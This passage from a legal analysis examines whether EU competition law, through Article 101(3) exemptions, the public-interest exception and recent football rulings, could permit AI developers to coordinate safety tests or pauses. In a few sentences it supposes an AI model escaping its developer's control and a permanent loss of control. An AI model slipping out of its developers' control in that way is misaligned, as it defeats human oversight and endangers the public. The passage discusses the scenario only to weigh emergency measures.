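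AI developers need the same argument, because a hospital may read two models' safety scores carefully and still buy the faster one, even if it is slightly more dangerous to third parties. *CECED* supports the claim that competition fails in such cases and that an agreement can correct the failure. Brook describes the environmental benefits as one of several justifications for the exemption, which seems about right. Brook also quotes the Commission's annual report for 2000, which praised the agreement's contribution to environmental objectives "for the benefit of present and future generations". That statement is especially useful for defending an agreement meant to benefit people not yet born.

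### Sharing oil in an emergency

The washing machine makers reduced a harm that happened every day. The closest precedent for an agreement about a disaster that might never happen is the European Commission's *Commission Decision Concerning a Proceeding under Article 85 of the EEC Treaty* (1983), usually called *International Energy Agency*. The decision allowed oil companies to cooperate in a system for sharing oil supplies in an emergency.

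The International Energy Agency was founded in 1974, after the first oil crisis. According to *Status of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Emergency Sharing System*, by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), each of the 21 member countries had promised to hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports and to prepare measures to cut its demand by at least 7% to 10% in a serious disruption. They had also promised to share the remaining oil if supplies fell by 7% or more.

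Governments could not run the IEA's emergency oil-sharing system without the oil companies, which held the information and moved the oil. According to the IEA's own history, companies had to advise the agency jointly, hand over confidential data for tests, and redirect oil in a crisis. During the 1973–74 crisis, they had thought that competition law prevented them from coordinating at all. They delayed some of the agency's early preparations until Washington and Brussels offered them protection from it.

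In 1976 the head of the Commission's competition department stated in a letter that the companies' planned cooperation was not in itself incompatible with the competition rules, provided that they respected certain conditions. By the early 1980s the companies doubted that the letter would protect them if a Member State or a private party sued. Several applied for an exemption, which the Commission granted in December 1983 for ten years, again with conditions.

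In February 1994 the Commission extended the exemption for another ten years. According to the IEA, nobody had ever activated the sharing system by then, because even the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 did not cause a 7% shortfall. The Commission therefore renewed an exemption for an agreement whose main benefit had never materialised. This helps AI developers, who will be unable to show after ten years without a catastrophe that their agreement prevented one, even if it was useful.

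Brook classifies *International Energy Agency* among the exemptions that rested on non-economic benefits, because the agreement helped distribute oil fairly between countries. That label is debatable, since a motorist or factory that can still buy oil in a shortage gets a more reliable supply of the product the companies sell. Even a defender of the narrow reading could accept security of supply as a benefit. An agreement that protects the public from an engineered pandemic gives AI customers no benefit as closely connected to the product.

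The oil companies also had government support. A treaty created the system, states decided how large a shortfall would activate it, and EU competition monitors attended the industry's meetings. In the pacing debate of 2026, AI developers were still asking for such support. And because the oil crisis of 1973–74 had already happened, nobody needed to be persuaded that such a crisis was possible or that individual companies had coped badly with it.

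The restriction was also dormant most of the time. In normal years the companies gave advice and took part in tests but kept competing for customers. By contrast, a testing standard applies to every new model, and an agreed delay restricts competition from the day it begins. Developers who want to rely on this precedent should therefore agree in advance what to do in an emergency. If a model escaped its developer's control, for example, the others might share detection tools, lend computing power and stop the model from running on their own systems. A 7% threshold was used to determine when an oil emergency had begun, but for AI an independent body would have to decide.

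A pause that starts automatically when one developer finds a dangerous capability would also be dormant at first. But it would resemble the oil system less once it took effect, because the oil companies moved supplies to where they were needed, while the AI developers would withhold theirs.

The 1976 letter had the same weakness as the Commission's current informal guidance, and companies can no longer apply for the stronger protection the oil companies obtained in 1983. Brook notes that the Commission, unlike a national authority, can still adopt a binding decision that an agreement is compatible with Article 101. It does so on its own initiative, so developers could ask for a decision but could not require it.

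The old approval procedure was slow. Exxon Chemical first applied for approval of its agreement with Shell in November 1991, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 May 1994* (1994) came two and a half years later. *CECED* also took more than two years. At that pace, a six-month pause in training AI models would have ended long before the Commission decided.

### Factories, nuclear power and shipping insurance

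Brook lists *Exxon/Shell*, *Philips-Osram* (1994) and *Ford/Volkswagen* as exemptions to which environmental and industrial policy considerations contributed. One should use such a list cautiously, because the wider benefits in *Ford/Volkswagen* made no difference to the result.

The same list includes two decisions closer to *CECED*, one on an energy-saving commitment by consumer electronics makers in 1998 and one on Austria's packaging waste schemes in 2004. The Commission also accepted benefits with no obvious basis in the Treaties at the time. In two mid-1980s decisions on bathroom fittings, it considered the survival of the traditional plumbing trade. If that was relevant to an exemption, it is hard to argue that public health is too remote from the market to be considered.

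Brook cites three exemption decisions from nuclear power and insurance, but does not record safety as the benefit that justified any of them. These industries seem more promising as precedents for AI safety because their companies plan for rare and very large losses. *United Reprocessors* (1976) concerned the reprocessing of nuclear fuel, *GEC-Weir Sodium Circulators* (1977) concerned pumps for nuclear reactors, and *P&I Clubs* (1985) concerned the mutual associations that insure shipowners against liability. The Commission referred to the environment in the pump case and to industrial policy in the other two, but only as added support for exemptions that rested mostly on other grounds.

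Brook explains that it is hard to tell how much such additional considerations counted. A developer can cite them to show that the Commission thought wider benefits worth mentioning. The car glass in *Asahi/Saint-Gobain* is still the better example of safety itself being an efficiency gain, although in that case it was the buyers who became safer.

### How often the Commission accepted non-economic benefits

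Brook's count is useful because well-known decisions can give a misleading picture of ordinary practice. It covers all the Commission's published Article 101 proceedings from 1958 to 2017, including informal opinions and press releases. For every case that mentioned the exemption, Brook recorded which benefits the companies claimed and which the Commission accepted, and sorted them into the three categories of benefit, with extra categories for doubtful ones. Brook counted instances of benefits rather than cases, because the Commission could accept several benefits in one proceeding.

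| Period | Proceedings in which the Commission granted an exemption | Direct economic | Indirect economic | Unclear whether economic | Non-economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1977 | 33 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1978–1987 | 39 | 46 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1988–April 2004 | 90 | 87 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| May 2004–2017 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In another 18 instances, the Commission either did not make the kind of benefit clear or accepted the exemption outright. Of all 213 instances, 12 (about 6%) involved a clearly non-economic benefit. All 12 came after *Metro I*, which supports Brook's view that the judgment made it possible to accept such benefits. Their share rose from 4% of instances in 1978–1987 to 8% in the following period. A broad interpretation was therefore a real but small part of the Commission's practice for 25 years.

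Brook acknowledges that the count has limits. It records what the Commission wrote, which may not be what persuaded it, and deciding whether a benefit such as a secure oil supply is economic takes judgement. The count also cannot show whether a non-economic benefit was necessary for the exemption. In *CECED*, for example, the buyers' savings might have been enough without the non-economic benefit.

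The last row shows that companies invoked the exemption in 45 proceedings from May 2004 to 2017, and the Commission never accepted it. It rejected the exemption outright in 24 instances. The stricter policy of 2004 explains only part of this result. Companies also no longer notified their agreements, so the Commission stopped seeing the harmless ones, and it chose to focus on cartels and other severe restrictions that were unlikely to qualify. No company in this period relied on a benefit that Brook could classify as clearly non-economic, so the Commission never had to say whether it would still accept one.

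The zero is therefore weak evidence that the Commission would reject a safety agreement, and it covers only the years up to 2017. The practical difficulty for a developer's lawyers is that the Commission's favourable decisions are more than 20 years old and were made under a procedure that no longer exists.

Marios Iacovides and Konstantinos Stylianou seem to have found something quite different from Brook. Their 2024 review produced the earlier figures on sustainability, 83% for the Commission and 29% for the EU courts. But they examined whether each institution endorsed sustainability as a goal when the subject came up, while Brook examined which benefits supported an exemption. The Commission can endorse sustainability in a decision that has nothing to do with Article 101(3). Galli and Santoni report that Iacovides and Stylianou also concluded that the Commission's public statements on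 sustainability went well beyond its decisions. Developers may therefore have reason to be cautious about relying on a commissioner's encouraging speech about AI safety.

### How national authorities divide

Brook also examined the national authorities of France, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom (then a Member State) from May 2004 to 2017. Companies relied on the exemption in 197 proceedings, and the authorities accepted it in 19, more than half of them in Hungary. None of the 19 rested on a benefit that was clearly non-economic. The authorities disagreed strongly about what they were willing to consider, but this seldom changed the outcome.

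The British and Hungarian authorities followed the Commission's 2004 Guidelines and considered only direct economic benefits. When the British authority assessed recommended payments to landowners for rural broadband cables in 2012, it considered costs and quality but not the effect of better connections on rural communities. In 2016 it refused to count better working conditions for fashion models, because the benefit had to reach consumers. The Hungarian authority excluded employment, support for research and freedom of the press. Both authorities would probably also have refused to count pandemic prevention as a benefit of an agreement between AI developers.

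The Dutch and French authorities were much more open. In 2014 the Dutch authority cleared a scheme by banks to keep cash machines in rural areas where they were unprofitable. The French authority accepted a pricing method for orthopaedic supports in 2007, partly because it helped the social security system, and said in 2009 that showing films more widely could be economic progress. Two months later, it called culture a general interest but doubted that this could justify a single price for digital books. It still considered public health and the environment in later cases, but didn't grant an exemption because of them.

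Several of the Dutch cases resemble safety agreements. In a 2011 opinion on shrimp fishing, the authority said that producers could limit overfishing as far as was indispensable to address concerns identified in scientific studies. Brook adds that the shrimp were not in danger at the time but limits might become necessary later. An agreement to delay AI development could follow that model by making the delay depend on a scientific finding and go no further than the finding required. The analogy is imperfect because fishermen who leave shrimp in the sea have more to sell later, and Brook could not decide whether the benefit was economic.

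In a second case, electricity producers planned to close coal-fired power stations together, which would have reduced output to give everyone cleaner air. In a third, called *Chicken of Tomorrow*, the industry wanted to stop selling chickens raised below minimum standards for the environment, public health and animal welfare. This is similar to a promise to withhold AI models that fail a safety test. The Dutch authority treated the wider benefits as relevant in both cases but found that they did not outweigh the harm to competition, so even an authority that accepts the broad reading will want to know how large the benefit is.

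Germany's authority took a middle position. It limited which kinds of benefit counted but not who had to receive them, so it considered industry-wide effects such as security of supply and closing gaps in internet coverage. It was also more willing to accept a restriction that was part of a public scheme. German law required packaging waste companies to coordinate their tenders but did not specify how, and in 2011 the authority accepted the method they had chosen. In 2017 it accepted a consortium to build warships for the German armed forces and kept its full reasoning confidential on security grounds.

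The packaging case suggests that if legislation required AI developers to coordinate their safety tests but left the details to them, they could defend those details as a necessary part of a public scheme. A private agreement that merely served the public interest would be much harder to defend in Germany.

### The Commission's objection to the Dutch rule

Late in 2015 the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs tried to make the broader approach a formal rule. It drafted an instruction that would have required the authority to consider long-term benefits to society as a whole. This would have been close to ideal for AI safety, where most of the benefit is of this kind. The Commission objected, according to Brook, that Article 101(3) covers only direct benefits, and the ministry abandoned the draft.

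The objection is hard to reconcile with *CECED*, in which the Commission had relied on benefits to society and said they could give users a fair share even if individual buyers gained nothing. It also looks dated now that the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines accept collective benefits. But those guidelines still require the benefit to reach consumers in the relevant market, so the Dutch draft might face an objection again.

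The Dutch authority then worked around the problem by announcing in December 2016 that it would not act against sustainability agreements with broad social support if the government, citizens' representatives and businesses were all in favour. This changed only the authority's enforcement priorities and left the meaning of "progress" as it was. AI developers might be able to show broad social support, since public concern about AI is widespread, but the consumers who sued over the alleged slowdown pact in California show that support would not be unanimous.

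### Which national rules could include AI safety

National rules have multiplied since Brook's study. Galli and Santoni compare those of Austria, Belgium, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom. They find that the rules differ in legal form, in how they define sustainability and in how they treat benefits to society as a whole. Belgium's guidelines, from April 2026, are the newest.

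Austria is the least promising for AI developers because its statutory exemption, though it gives companies more certainty than a policy paper, covers only the environment. An agreement to test AI models for biological misuse protects people rather than ecosystems, and an argument that a pandemic or a loss of control would also harm nature would look contrived. Greece is the most promising on paper. Its "sandbox", which lets companies try out cooperation under the authority's supervision, is based on the public interest, and that obviously includes preventing mass casualties. The Netherlands falls in between. Galli and Santoni call its policy a broad safe harbour, meaning that companies it covers need not fear enforcement, but developers would still have to persuade the authority that AI safety is a form of sustainability.

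None of these rules can solve the problem alone, because the leading AI models are sold throughout the EU. An agreement about them affects trade between Member States, so Article 101 applies and overrides any conflicting national competition law. Under the Court of Justice's 2011 judgment in *Tele2 Polska*, as Brook explains, a national authority can find that it has no grounds for action but cannot declare the agreement lawful. The Commission or another national authority may still bring a case and reach the opposite conclusion.

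## What the football rulings of 2023 to 2026 changed

Developers encouraged by the old exemption decisions still have to deal with the Court of Justice's newest judgments, most of which concern rules that football bodies made for clubs, players and agents. In the football judgments, which began in December 2023, the Court limited which agreements can escape Article 101(1) on public-interest grounds and restated what companies must prove to obtain an exemption.

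### The public-interest exception

An agreement that restricts competition can fall outside Article 101(1) because it serves a legitimate public aim. The Court created this exception in *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants, and the Court accepted the ban because the Bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions for doping, and the Court accepted the anti-doping rules, which were meant to keep sport fair and protect athletes' health.

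The CJEU set out the current test in *ROGON and Others* (2026). The companies must pursue a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive. Their means must be genuinely necessary, so the exception fails if a less restrictive measure would work as well. The harm to competition must be proportionate to the aim, and the agreement must not eliminate all competition.

This test suits catastrophic AI risk much better than the first condition does. Developers would not have to show that preventing a pandemic makes their product cheaper or better, or that their customers receive a fair share of the benefit. The Court requires an aim that is not purely economic, so a developer can give preventing mass deaths as its aim.

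The developers would still have to prove their case with convincing arguments and evidence. They also couldn't use a safety aim to justify unrelated clauses. In *ROGON*, the CJEU held that provisions with different aims or effects need separate assessments, unless they are so closely connected that separating them would be artificial. If a testing agreement also fixed the price of access to tested models, the developers would have to justify the price clause separately.

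### How *Superleague* closed the exception to restrictions by object

In April 2021 twelve leading football clubs announced a new European competition, the Super League. The rules of FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required their prior approval for new competitions and allowed them to sanction clubs and players who joined an unapproved one. The CJEU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) that such rules restrict competition by object if no transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria govern approval.

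The Court also held that the public-interest exception does not cover restrictions by object. It explained in a 2024 judgment on FIFA's transfer rules that the harm from such restrictions is too great to be justified and proportionate. Companies responsible for these restrictions can defend them only under Article 101(3).

Commentators disagree about whether the Court was right. In Chillin'Competition's *The hack-trick of football judgments and Article 101(1) TFEU (I)* (2026), the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo calls the Court's position "obvious and inevitable". Wolters Kluwer's *Justifications for Anticompetitive Agreements* calls the position a mistake but accepts that it is now the law.

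The change is probably decisive for an agreed delay. Article 101(1) lists limits on technical development among its examples of prohibited agreements, and in the Irish beef case the Court treated a joint reduction of capacity as a restriction by object. If a court classified a delay in the same way, the developers could no longer argue that public safety takes their agreement outside Article 101(1). They would need an exemption, which could depend on whether a lower risk of catastrophe is an efficiency gain.

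A shared pre-release testing standard is more likely to keep both routes open. In *RRC Sports*, a July 2026 judgment on FIFA's rules for players' agents, the Court did not treat even a cap on agents' fees as a restriction by object. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, the Court reasoned that the cap was not a rigid price ceiling and left room for competition on price and quality. Developers that agree on a minimum test can also compete on price, capability and extra safety. But the Commission treated the washing machine makers' minimum standard as a restriction by object, so the developers should prepare a case for exemption too.

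*Superleague* also restated the first condition. Companies must show, with a sufficient degree of probability, that their agreement achieves "efficiency gains" in the sectors or markets concerned, and establish how large those gains are. The gains must pass the 1966 test from *Consten and Grundig*.

The Court now uses the Commission's term, "efficiency gains", but this is only weak support for the narrow reading, because the Court used it together with that older test and the Treaty's reference to technical or economic progress. The Court's reference to the "sectors or markets concerned" is a bigger problem for AI developers, since most of the benefit of a safety test falls outside those sectors or markets.

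A body's public role does not make the exemption easier to get either. The International Skating Union had threatened to ban skaters for competing in events it had not authorised. The Commission found a restriction by object and no benefits that could justify applying Article 101(3), according to CEPC (2024), a Spanish public research centre.

### Whether an emergency changes the classification

Developers might argue that an emergency keeps a delay from being a restriction by object. Their best authority is the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026), which concerned an agreement that Portuguese football clubs made at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

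Portugal's football league suspended the season on 12 March 2020, with ten rounds left to play. On 7 April the first-division clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended a contract unilaterally because of the pandemic, and second-division clubs joined the next day. The clubs did not know whether the season would resume, and many players' contracts were due to end on 30 June. Without the agreement, richer clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the last matches.

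The Court called the agreement a manifest restriction of competition for players and compared it to rivals sharing out their sources of supply. But it told the Portuguese court to consider the circumstances before deciding whether the agreement was a restriction by object. A pandemic does not by itself justify an exception to Article 101(1), but it can affect how harmful an agreement is to competition. The clubs also had an aim that favoured competition, because stable teams would keep the contest on the pitch fair.

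Suppose an AI model escaped its developer's control and the leading developers agreed to stop training similar models for three weeks. They could cite *Tondela* to show that a court must consider the emergency. But the CJEU listed limits on production capacity among the most harmful kinds of cartel, and a court may examine the circumstances of such conduct only as far as strictly necessary. The clubs' agreement in *Tondela* called for a fuller examination.

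The developers' aim would be an even bigger obstacle. The Court distinguished the clubs' wish to preserve competition from aims that are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". Preventing deaths is legitimate but neutral for competition between AI developers. The developers probably could not rely on *Tondela* to avoid the stricter classification unless they showed that the pause also protected competition, for example because the escaped model was disabling rivals' systems. The circumstances would give even less support to a six-month delay agreed before any incident.

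In the Portuguese case, the competition authority ordered the clubs to suspend their agreement after seven weeks, almost six years before the Court of Justice ruled. An authority could suspend an agreement to pause AI development just as quickly. If the developers later won in court, the ruling might come too late for the pause to serve its purpose.

### Emiliou's wider idea of progress

Because restrictions by object can be justified only under Article 101(3), it matters more which benefits that provision covers. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou addressed this in his non-binding Opinion of 15 May 2025 in *RRC Sports*.

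Wolters Kluwer reports that Emiliou argued the first condition includes non-economic benefits if they have "tangible positive repercussions" on the relevant market or on markets strictly connected to it. For example, he thought a rule that prevents the abusive exploitation of young athletes could count because it makes the "football ecosystem" work better. His argument is the main source of the market-linked reading.

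Emiliou considered his approach consistent with earlier judgments, and he did not equate "economic progress" with economic growth. He also wanted competition law to match free movement law, under which companies and associations can defend restrictions on public-interest grounds. Otherwise, a football rule that protects young players might be lawful under free movement law but unlawful under competition law, with no way to defend it if a court classified it as a restriction by object.

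He would also require less evidence than the Commission, whose 2004 Guidelines he criticised as too strict. In his view, an association does not have to quantify the benefit, but needs adequate reasons and evidence that it is real. That would help AI developers, who cannot reliably estimate the probability of a pandemic. However, *Superleague* requires companies to establish the extent of their gains, so developers should quantify them where they can.

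The young athletes in Emiliou's example work in the market that the rule improves, whereas most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have no such role in the market for AI models. Counting everyone whom AI might affect as part of an "AI ecosystem" would supply a link to the market, but the requirement of such a link would then exclude nothing.

The strength of the link to the AI market depends on the danger. An AI-assisted attack on a data centre could interrupt both AI services and ordinary cloud computing, so preventing one would tangibly benefit two closely connected markets. The link is less direct for biological misuse, where a government might order models offline after an attack or customers might lose trust in them. A permanent loss of control could destroy the AI market, but it would also destroy unrelated markets, such as those for shoes and bread, so it is hard to say that the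 benefit of preventing it is strictly connected to AI.

Emiliou's wording also leaves unclear how much of the benefit counts. Suppose a testing standard is worth €300 million a year to the public and another €20 million to AI customers through fewer interruptions, but causes delays that cost those customers €50 million. If an effect on the market is only a condition for counting the benefit, the €20 million meets it and the whole €320 million counts. If that effect is also the measure of the benefit, only the €20 million counts, and the developers fail because it is less than the €50 million cost. The phrase "provided that" in the Opinion supports the first reading, but the *MasterCard* judgment also leaves unclear how large the customers' own gain must be.

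Even under the more generous interpretation, the customers in this example are €30 million worse off. Emiliou would add up the benefits to different groups of users before weighing them against the harm. Wolters Kluwer objects that *Superleague* requires a positive effect on each group that suffers harm. The objection concerns the second condition, but it means that satisfying the first would not be enough for these developers.

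The same commentary also goes further than Emiliou in another respect. Its example is an agreement that reduces pollution by €100 million a year and makes a product €5 more expensive for 500,000 buyers, who would pay only €4 extra for a cleaner product. The buyers lose €500,000 in total, but the author thinks they probably still receive a fair share because society gains so much more. AI developers would welcome that approach, but it is hard to reconcile with the commentary's own interpretation of *Superleague*.

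The commentary mainly criticises Emiliou for making the exemption overlap almost completely with the public-interest exception. It suggests that using the exception for public-interest aims and keeping Article 101(3) for economic efficiency would be more elegant. Since *Superleague*, however, the exception has not been open to every agreement, so under this division the parties to an agreed delay could not rely on their main justification. Emiliou's approach would fill that gap.

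### What the Court said in *RRC Sports*

FIFA's 2022 regulations required players' agents to hold a licence, capped their fees and restricted when they could approach new clients. A German agent and his company asked a court in Mainz to stop FIFA from applying several of the rules. The Mainz court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law, and the Court gave judgment on 16 July 2026.

The published summaries don't show whether the Court adopted or rejected Emiliou's test for non-economic benefits. The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest July 2026* (2026), which contains the Court's own abstract of the judgment, doesn't mention the test. Neither do White & Case or Latham & Watkins' *The CJEU's Next Wave on Sports and Competition* (2026). That suggests the Court didn't address the test, but a summary can omit an important sentence. A lawyer should check the judgment's full reasoning on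 the exemption, including paragraphs 224 to 233, before telling a judge that the Court didn't address it. Until then, the test is best cited as an Advocate General's view and not as settled law.

The Court did say something new about efficiency gains. According to the CJEU's abstract, it accepted that stopping agents from profiting from "market anomalies", as FIFA wanted to do, could imply efficiency gains in the market for agents' services or the employment market for players and coaches. More generally, it said that correcting a market failure can in principle generate "economic efficiency gains", though the Mainz court would have to check whether FIFA's rules did so.

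This may help AI developers more than Emiliou's test does. Harm to outsiders that a product's price doesn't reflect is a standard example of market failure. If an AI race causes such harm, an agreement on proper testing corrects a market failure. The developers could then call the correction an economic efficiency gain, without having to persuade the court to accept non-economic benefits.

The argument is weak in one respect, because the failures in *RRC Sports*, such as a lack of transparency about agents' pay, harmed people who took part in the markets concerned, and the Court expected the gains to arise in those markets. It didn't say that companies may count the benefit of correcting a failure that harms people outside the market. *CECED* is a better precedent here, because the Commission counted a reduction in pollution that the buyers of washing machines ignored. Together the two cases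 support a respectable argument, but no court has yet accepted it for a danger like AI.

The Court treated the same aim differently under the public-interest exception. It held that correcting market anomalies is a purely economic aim and therefore doesn't qualify (Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, 2026, *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance of Ancillary Services*). Minimum ethical standards and the protection of inexperienced players can qualify. Developers who want to use both routes therefore need to describe the same agreement in two ways, emphasising the lives it protects for the exception and the failure of competition it corrects for the exemption.

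A defender of the narrow reading could infer that the Court assigned economic aims to Article 101(3) and other aims to the exception. The phrase "economic efficiency gains" gives this some support. But the Court was discussing an economic benefit that FIFA had claimed, so the word "economic" doesn't necessarily limit what others may claim.

One of FIFA's rules failed the first condition outright. It barred agents from approaching a player who had an exclusive contract with another agent until the last two months of that contract, but the player's current agent could renegotiate at any time. According to Batchelor and colleagues, the Court held that the rule could not generate efficiency gains because it favoured agents who already had clients.

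AI developers could easily make the same mistake. If a testing standard applied only to new models, the signatories could keep selling older models that might fail the tests, while a newcomer would have to pass before selling anything. This exemption would favour the companies that drafted the standard and undermine their claim that it is about risk. They should test existing models too, or show that those models lack the dangerous capabilities.

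### Whether AI developers resemble a football federation

The public-interest exception comes from cases about bodies that make rules for a profession or a sport. AI has no equivalent of FIFA. The closest may be the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced models.

The Forum could fit the case law in some respects. The German football federation in *ROGON* counted as an "association of undertakings" (a body that represents companies) because the clubs behind it carry on economic activities. The Forum's members plainly do too. The CJEU also noted that the exception can apply outside sport, including to professional bodies' rules on minimum fees.

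The Forum would not necessarily need a government mandate. Emiliou thought public authorities must at least have accepted a body's self-regulation, but added that simply tolerating it could be enough. In *RRC Sports*, according to White & Case, the Court let FIFA rely on public-interest aims even though no public authority had given it that task. If a Member State gave the Forum genuine regulatory powers, rules made under those powers could fall outside competition law.

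Developers' arrangements also don't have to be formal rules of an association to qualify for the exception. In *Tondela*, the CJEU held that the exception can apply to any coordination between an association and its members, rejecting the argument by the Portuguese authority and the Commission that it covers only conduct that might take the form of such rules. But the clubs had acted with the league's support, so a private deal between a few developers without any association would have a weaker claim to the exception.

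*ROGON* matters for safety rules that affect companies outside the group. The German federation's rules required players' agents to register and banned commissions on transfers of minors, although agents were not members. The Court held that the exception could still apply, because a federation may need rules that affect the whole "ecosystem" it regulates. By analogy, the Forum's members might agree to sell models with dangerous biological capabilities only through resellers that verify their customers. The effect on resellers would not by itself rule out the exception.

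*ROGON* was about outsiders who bear the burden of a rule. It doesn't establish that benefits to outsiders count as efficiency gains under Article 101(3), so it does little to help developers defend an agreed delay.

The Forum also differs considerably from a football federation. Football clubs need common rules because they can't produce a match without an opponent. Common safety rules may be desirable for AI, but a developer can build and sell a model without its rivals' cooperation. FIFA can also enforce its rules by refusing licences and imposing sanctions, while a developer that dislikes the Forum's rules can leave or never join. If important developers stayed outside, a court might doubt that the agreement was suitable for reducing the risk.

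Emiliou also thought that a rule-making body should be transparent and give those affected a genuine chance to participate. A standard that the largest AI developers wrote in private would do badly by that measure. Those developers would be in a stronger position if smaller developers, independent scientists and public health experts helped to write the standard, and if an outside body decided who met it.

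### Whether safety rules are for public authorities

A court could accept all of this and still say that it is not for companies to decide how safe a rival's product must be. The usual authority for this objection is *Hilti* (1991), a judgment of the Court of First Instance. Hilti made nail guns and the nails and cartridges for them, and it tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous.

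The court rejected the defence. The United Kingdom had laws against selling dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, and Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. The court held that it was not a dominant company's role to act on its own initiative against products it regarded, rightly or wrongly, as dangerous or inferior.

*Hilti* concerned abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 TFEU prohibits, by a company that acted against its competitors' products, whereas these developers would be agreeing to test their own models. The Commission's acceptance of safer tyres and car glass also shows that safety can be an efficiency gain even where public safety rules exist. The judgment would be much more damaging to an agreement that kept outsiders from selling their models, for instance if its members persuaded cloud companies not to host any model that hadn't passed the signatories'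 tests.

The developers' best reply is that *Hilti* depended on there being an authority that could deal with the danger. If no authority has limited how much help a model may give with biological weapons, telling developers to leave the matter to the authorities leaves the danger in place. The Court has also allowed private bodies such as FIFA to pursue public aims without a mandate, so *Hilti* can't mean that only governments may make protective rules.

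But the reply fails wherever a public rule already covers the danger, and the EU's AI Act covers some of it. Legislators may also have deliberately left out a detailed limit because they decided that a stricter rule would cost too much. Developers should therefore take their evidence to the authorities first, which Hilti didn't do. If the authorities have no rule and don't object, the developers can adopt a temporary one that lapses when a public rule replaces it.

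## Whether the Treaty's integration clauses reach AI safety

Developers who rely on the broad reading must name a Treaty objective that reducing catastrophic AI risk would serve. They are most likely to find one in the integration clauses, which require the EU to consider certain objectives, such as environmental protection, in its other policies. None of these clauses mentions AI or any other dangerous technology.

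### What an integration clause does

The EU can act only where the Treaties give it a power, and normally only for the purposes that go with that power. *Stop the Integration Principle?* (Jans, 2011) describes two effects of the environmental clause, now Article 11 TFEU. The clause lets the EU pursue environmental aims when it uses other powers, such as those over trade or transport. In Jans's opinion, it also requires judges and officials to interpret the rest of EU law in the light of the Treaty's environmental objectives.

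The second effect is the relevant one for a safety agreement, because a judge has to interpret the word "progress". *Concordia Bus* (2002), which Jans cites, is a good example of how a clause can influence the interpretation of a word. Helsinki had invited companies to bid for a bus route and gave extra points for quieter buses with lower nitrogen oxide emissions. EU procurement rules required the city to choose the "economically most advantageous" bid, and a losing bidder objected to the extra points. The Court of Justice held that the criteria didn't all have to be purely economic. It cited the environmental clause and allowed the points, provided they related to the service the city was buying.

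A developer could argue that if "economically" leaves room for cleaner air, so does "economic progress". The analogy fits the wording well but the facts less well, because Helsinki was a public authority choosing a supplier, whereas the developers would be private companies restricting competition. The required link to the service is also closer to the market-linked reading than to the broad one.

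### Whether a clause can exempt an agreement by itself

The dispute is mainly about how strongly an integration clause should influence the way judges interpret the four conditions. In theory the clause could also create a new ground of exemption, so that an agreement with enough environmental benefit would be lawful even if it failed one of the conditions. Even the clause's supporters generally don't go that far, and the Commission treats the four conditions as exhaustive.

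Suzanne Kingston, now a judge at the General Court, wrote in the propositions accompanying her doctoral thesis, *The role of environmental protection in EC competition law and policy* (Kingston, 2009), that the clause applies "just as forcefully" to competition policy as to other fields, and that authorities are obliged to consider the environment. Her reason, given in *Why environmental protection goals should play a role in EU competition policy* (Kingston, 2011), is that the Treaties form a coherent system, so where a provision is open to several interpretations, judges should choose one that helps the EU's other objectives. "Technical or economic progress", which the drafters never defined, is open to several interpretations. Her argument rests on the coherence of the Treaties, not on anything special about the environment, so it ought to extend to other objectives, such as health.

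Nowag, in *Competition Law's Sustainability Gap?*, agrees that Article 11 applies to competition law but puts more weight on its limits. An authority can balance an environmental benefit against a loss of competition only within the boundaries of the competition rules, so companies may need to translate the benefit "into the language of competition law". Besides counting the lives an agreement might save, AI developers must therefore explain why saving them amounts to an improvement or to progress under Article 101(3), and then satisfy its other three conditions.

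Galli and Santoni similarly describe Article 11, together with Article 37 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as a constitutional floor. They argue that an authority may not treat environmental sustainability as irrelevant, but that the structure of the exemption does not change. Holmes (2023), in *Climate change sustainability and competition law*, concludes that the authorities' approach needs to change, not the law.

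*EU Antitrust in Support of the Green Deal* is much more critical. It argues that the Dutch and Commission proposals for greener competition policy go beyond the principles that keep enforcement objective, and that the exemption puts the competitive process ahead of efficiency gains. This criticism is mainly about consumer benefit, indispensability and the elimination of competition. Even if it is right, a judge would still have to decide whether a less dangerous technology is "progress".

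The Commission's record suggests that the clause has less effect than its supporters would like. Kingston recounts the history in her contribution to *Sustainability and competition policy* (De Backer, Burnside and colleagues, 2023). In 1996 the Commission accepted that environmental benefits could help meet the first condition. Its 2001 guidelines had a chapter on environmental agreements, which had to reduce pressure on the environment compared with taking no action. The Commission narrowed its approach in 2004, dropped the chapter in 2010 and adopted a broader one only in 2023. Throughout those years the Treaty provided that environmental requirements "must be integrated" into EU policies. Either the Commission disregarded the clause for almost two decades, or the clause is loose enough to permit both approaches, and neither possibility offers a developer much reassurance.

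The clause has had a stronger effect on State aid, which the Treaty also regulates in its chapter on competition. In *Austria v Commission* (2020), which Nowag cites, Austria challenged the Commission's approval of British aid for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. The Court of Justice dismissed the challenge but held that the Commission can't approve aid for an activity that breaches EU environmental rules. The clause served there as a reason to refuse approval, whereas developers need it as a reason to allow a restriction.

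A company that thinks an authority gave an integration clause too little weight may also struggle to prove it. In *Bettati* (1998), as Jans explains, the Court reviewed a regulation on ozone-depleting substances against the Treaty's environmental objectives, but only for manifest error. It applied that lenient standard because the legislature had to weigh several objectives. The meaning of "progress" in Article 101(3), however, is a question of law, which the courts decide for themselves.

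### The wording of the possible clauses

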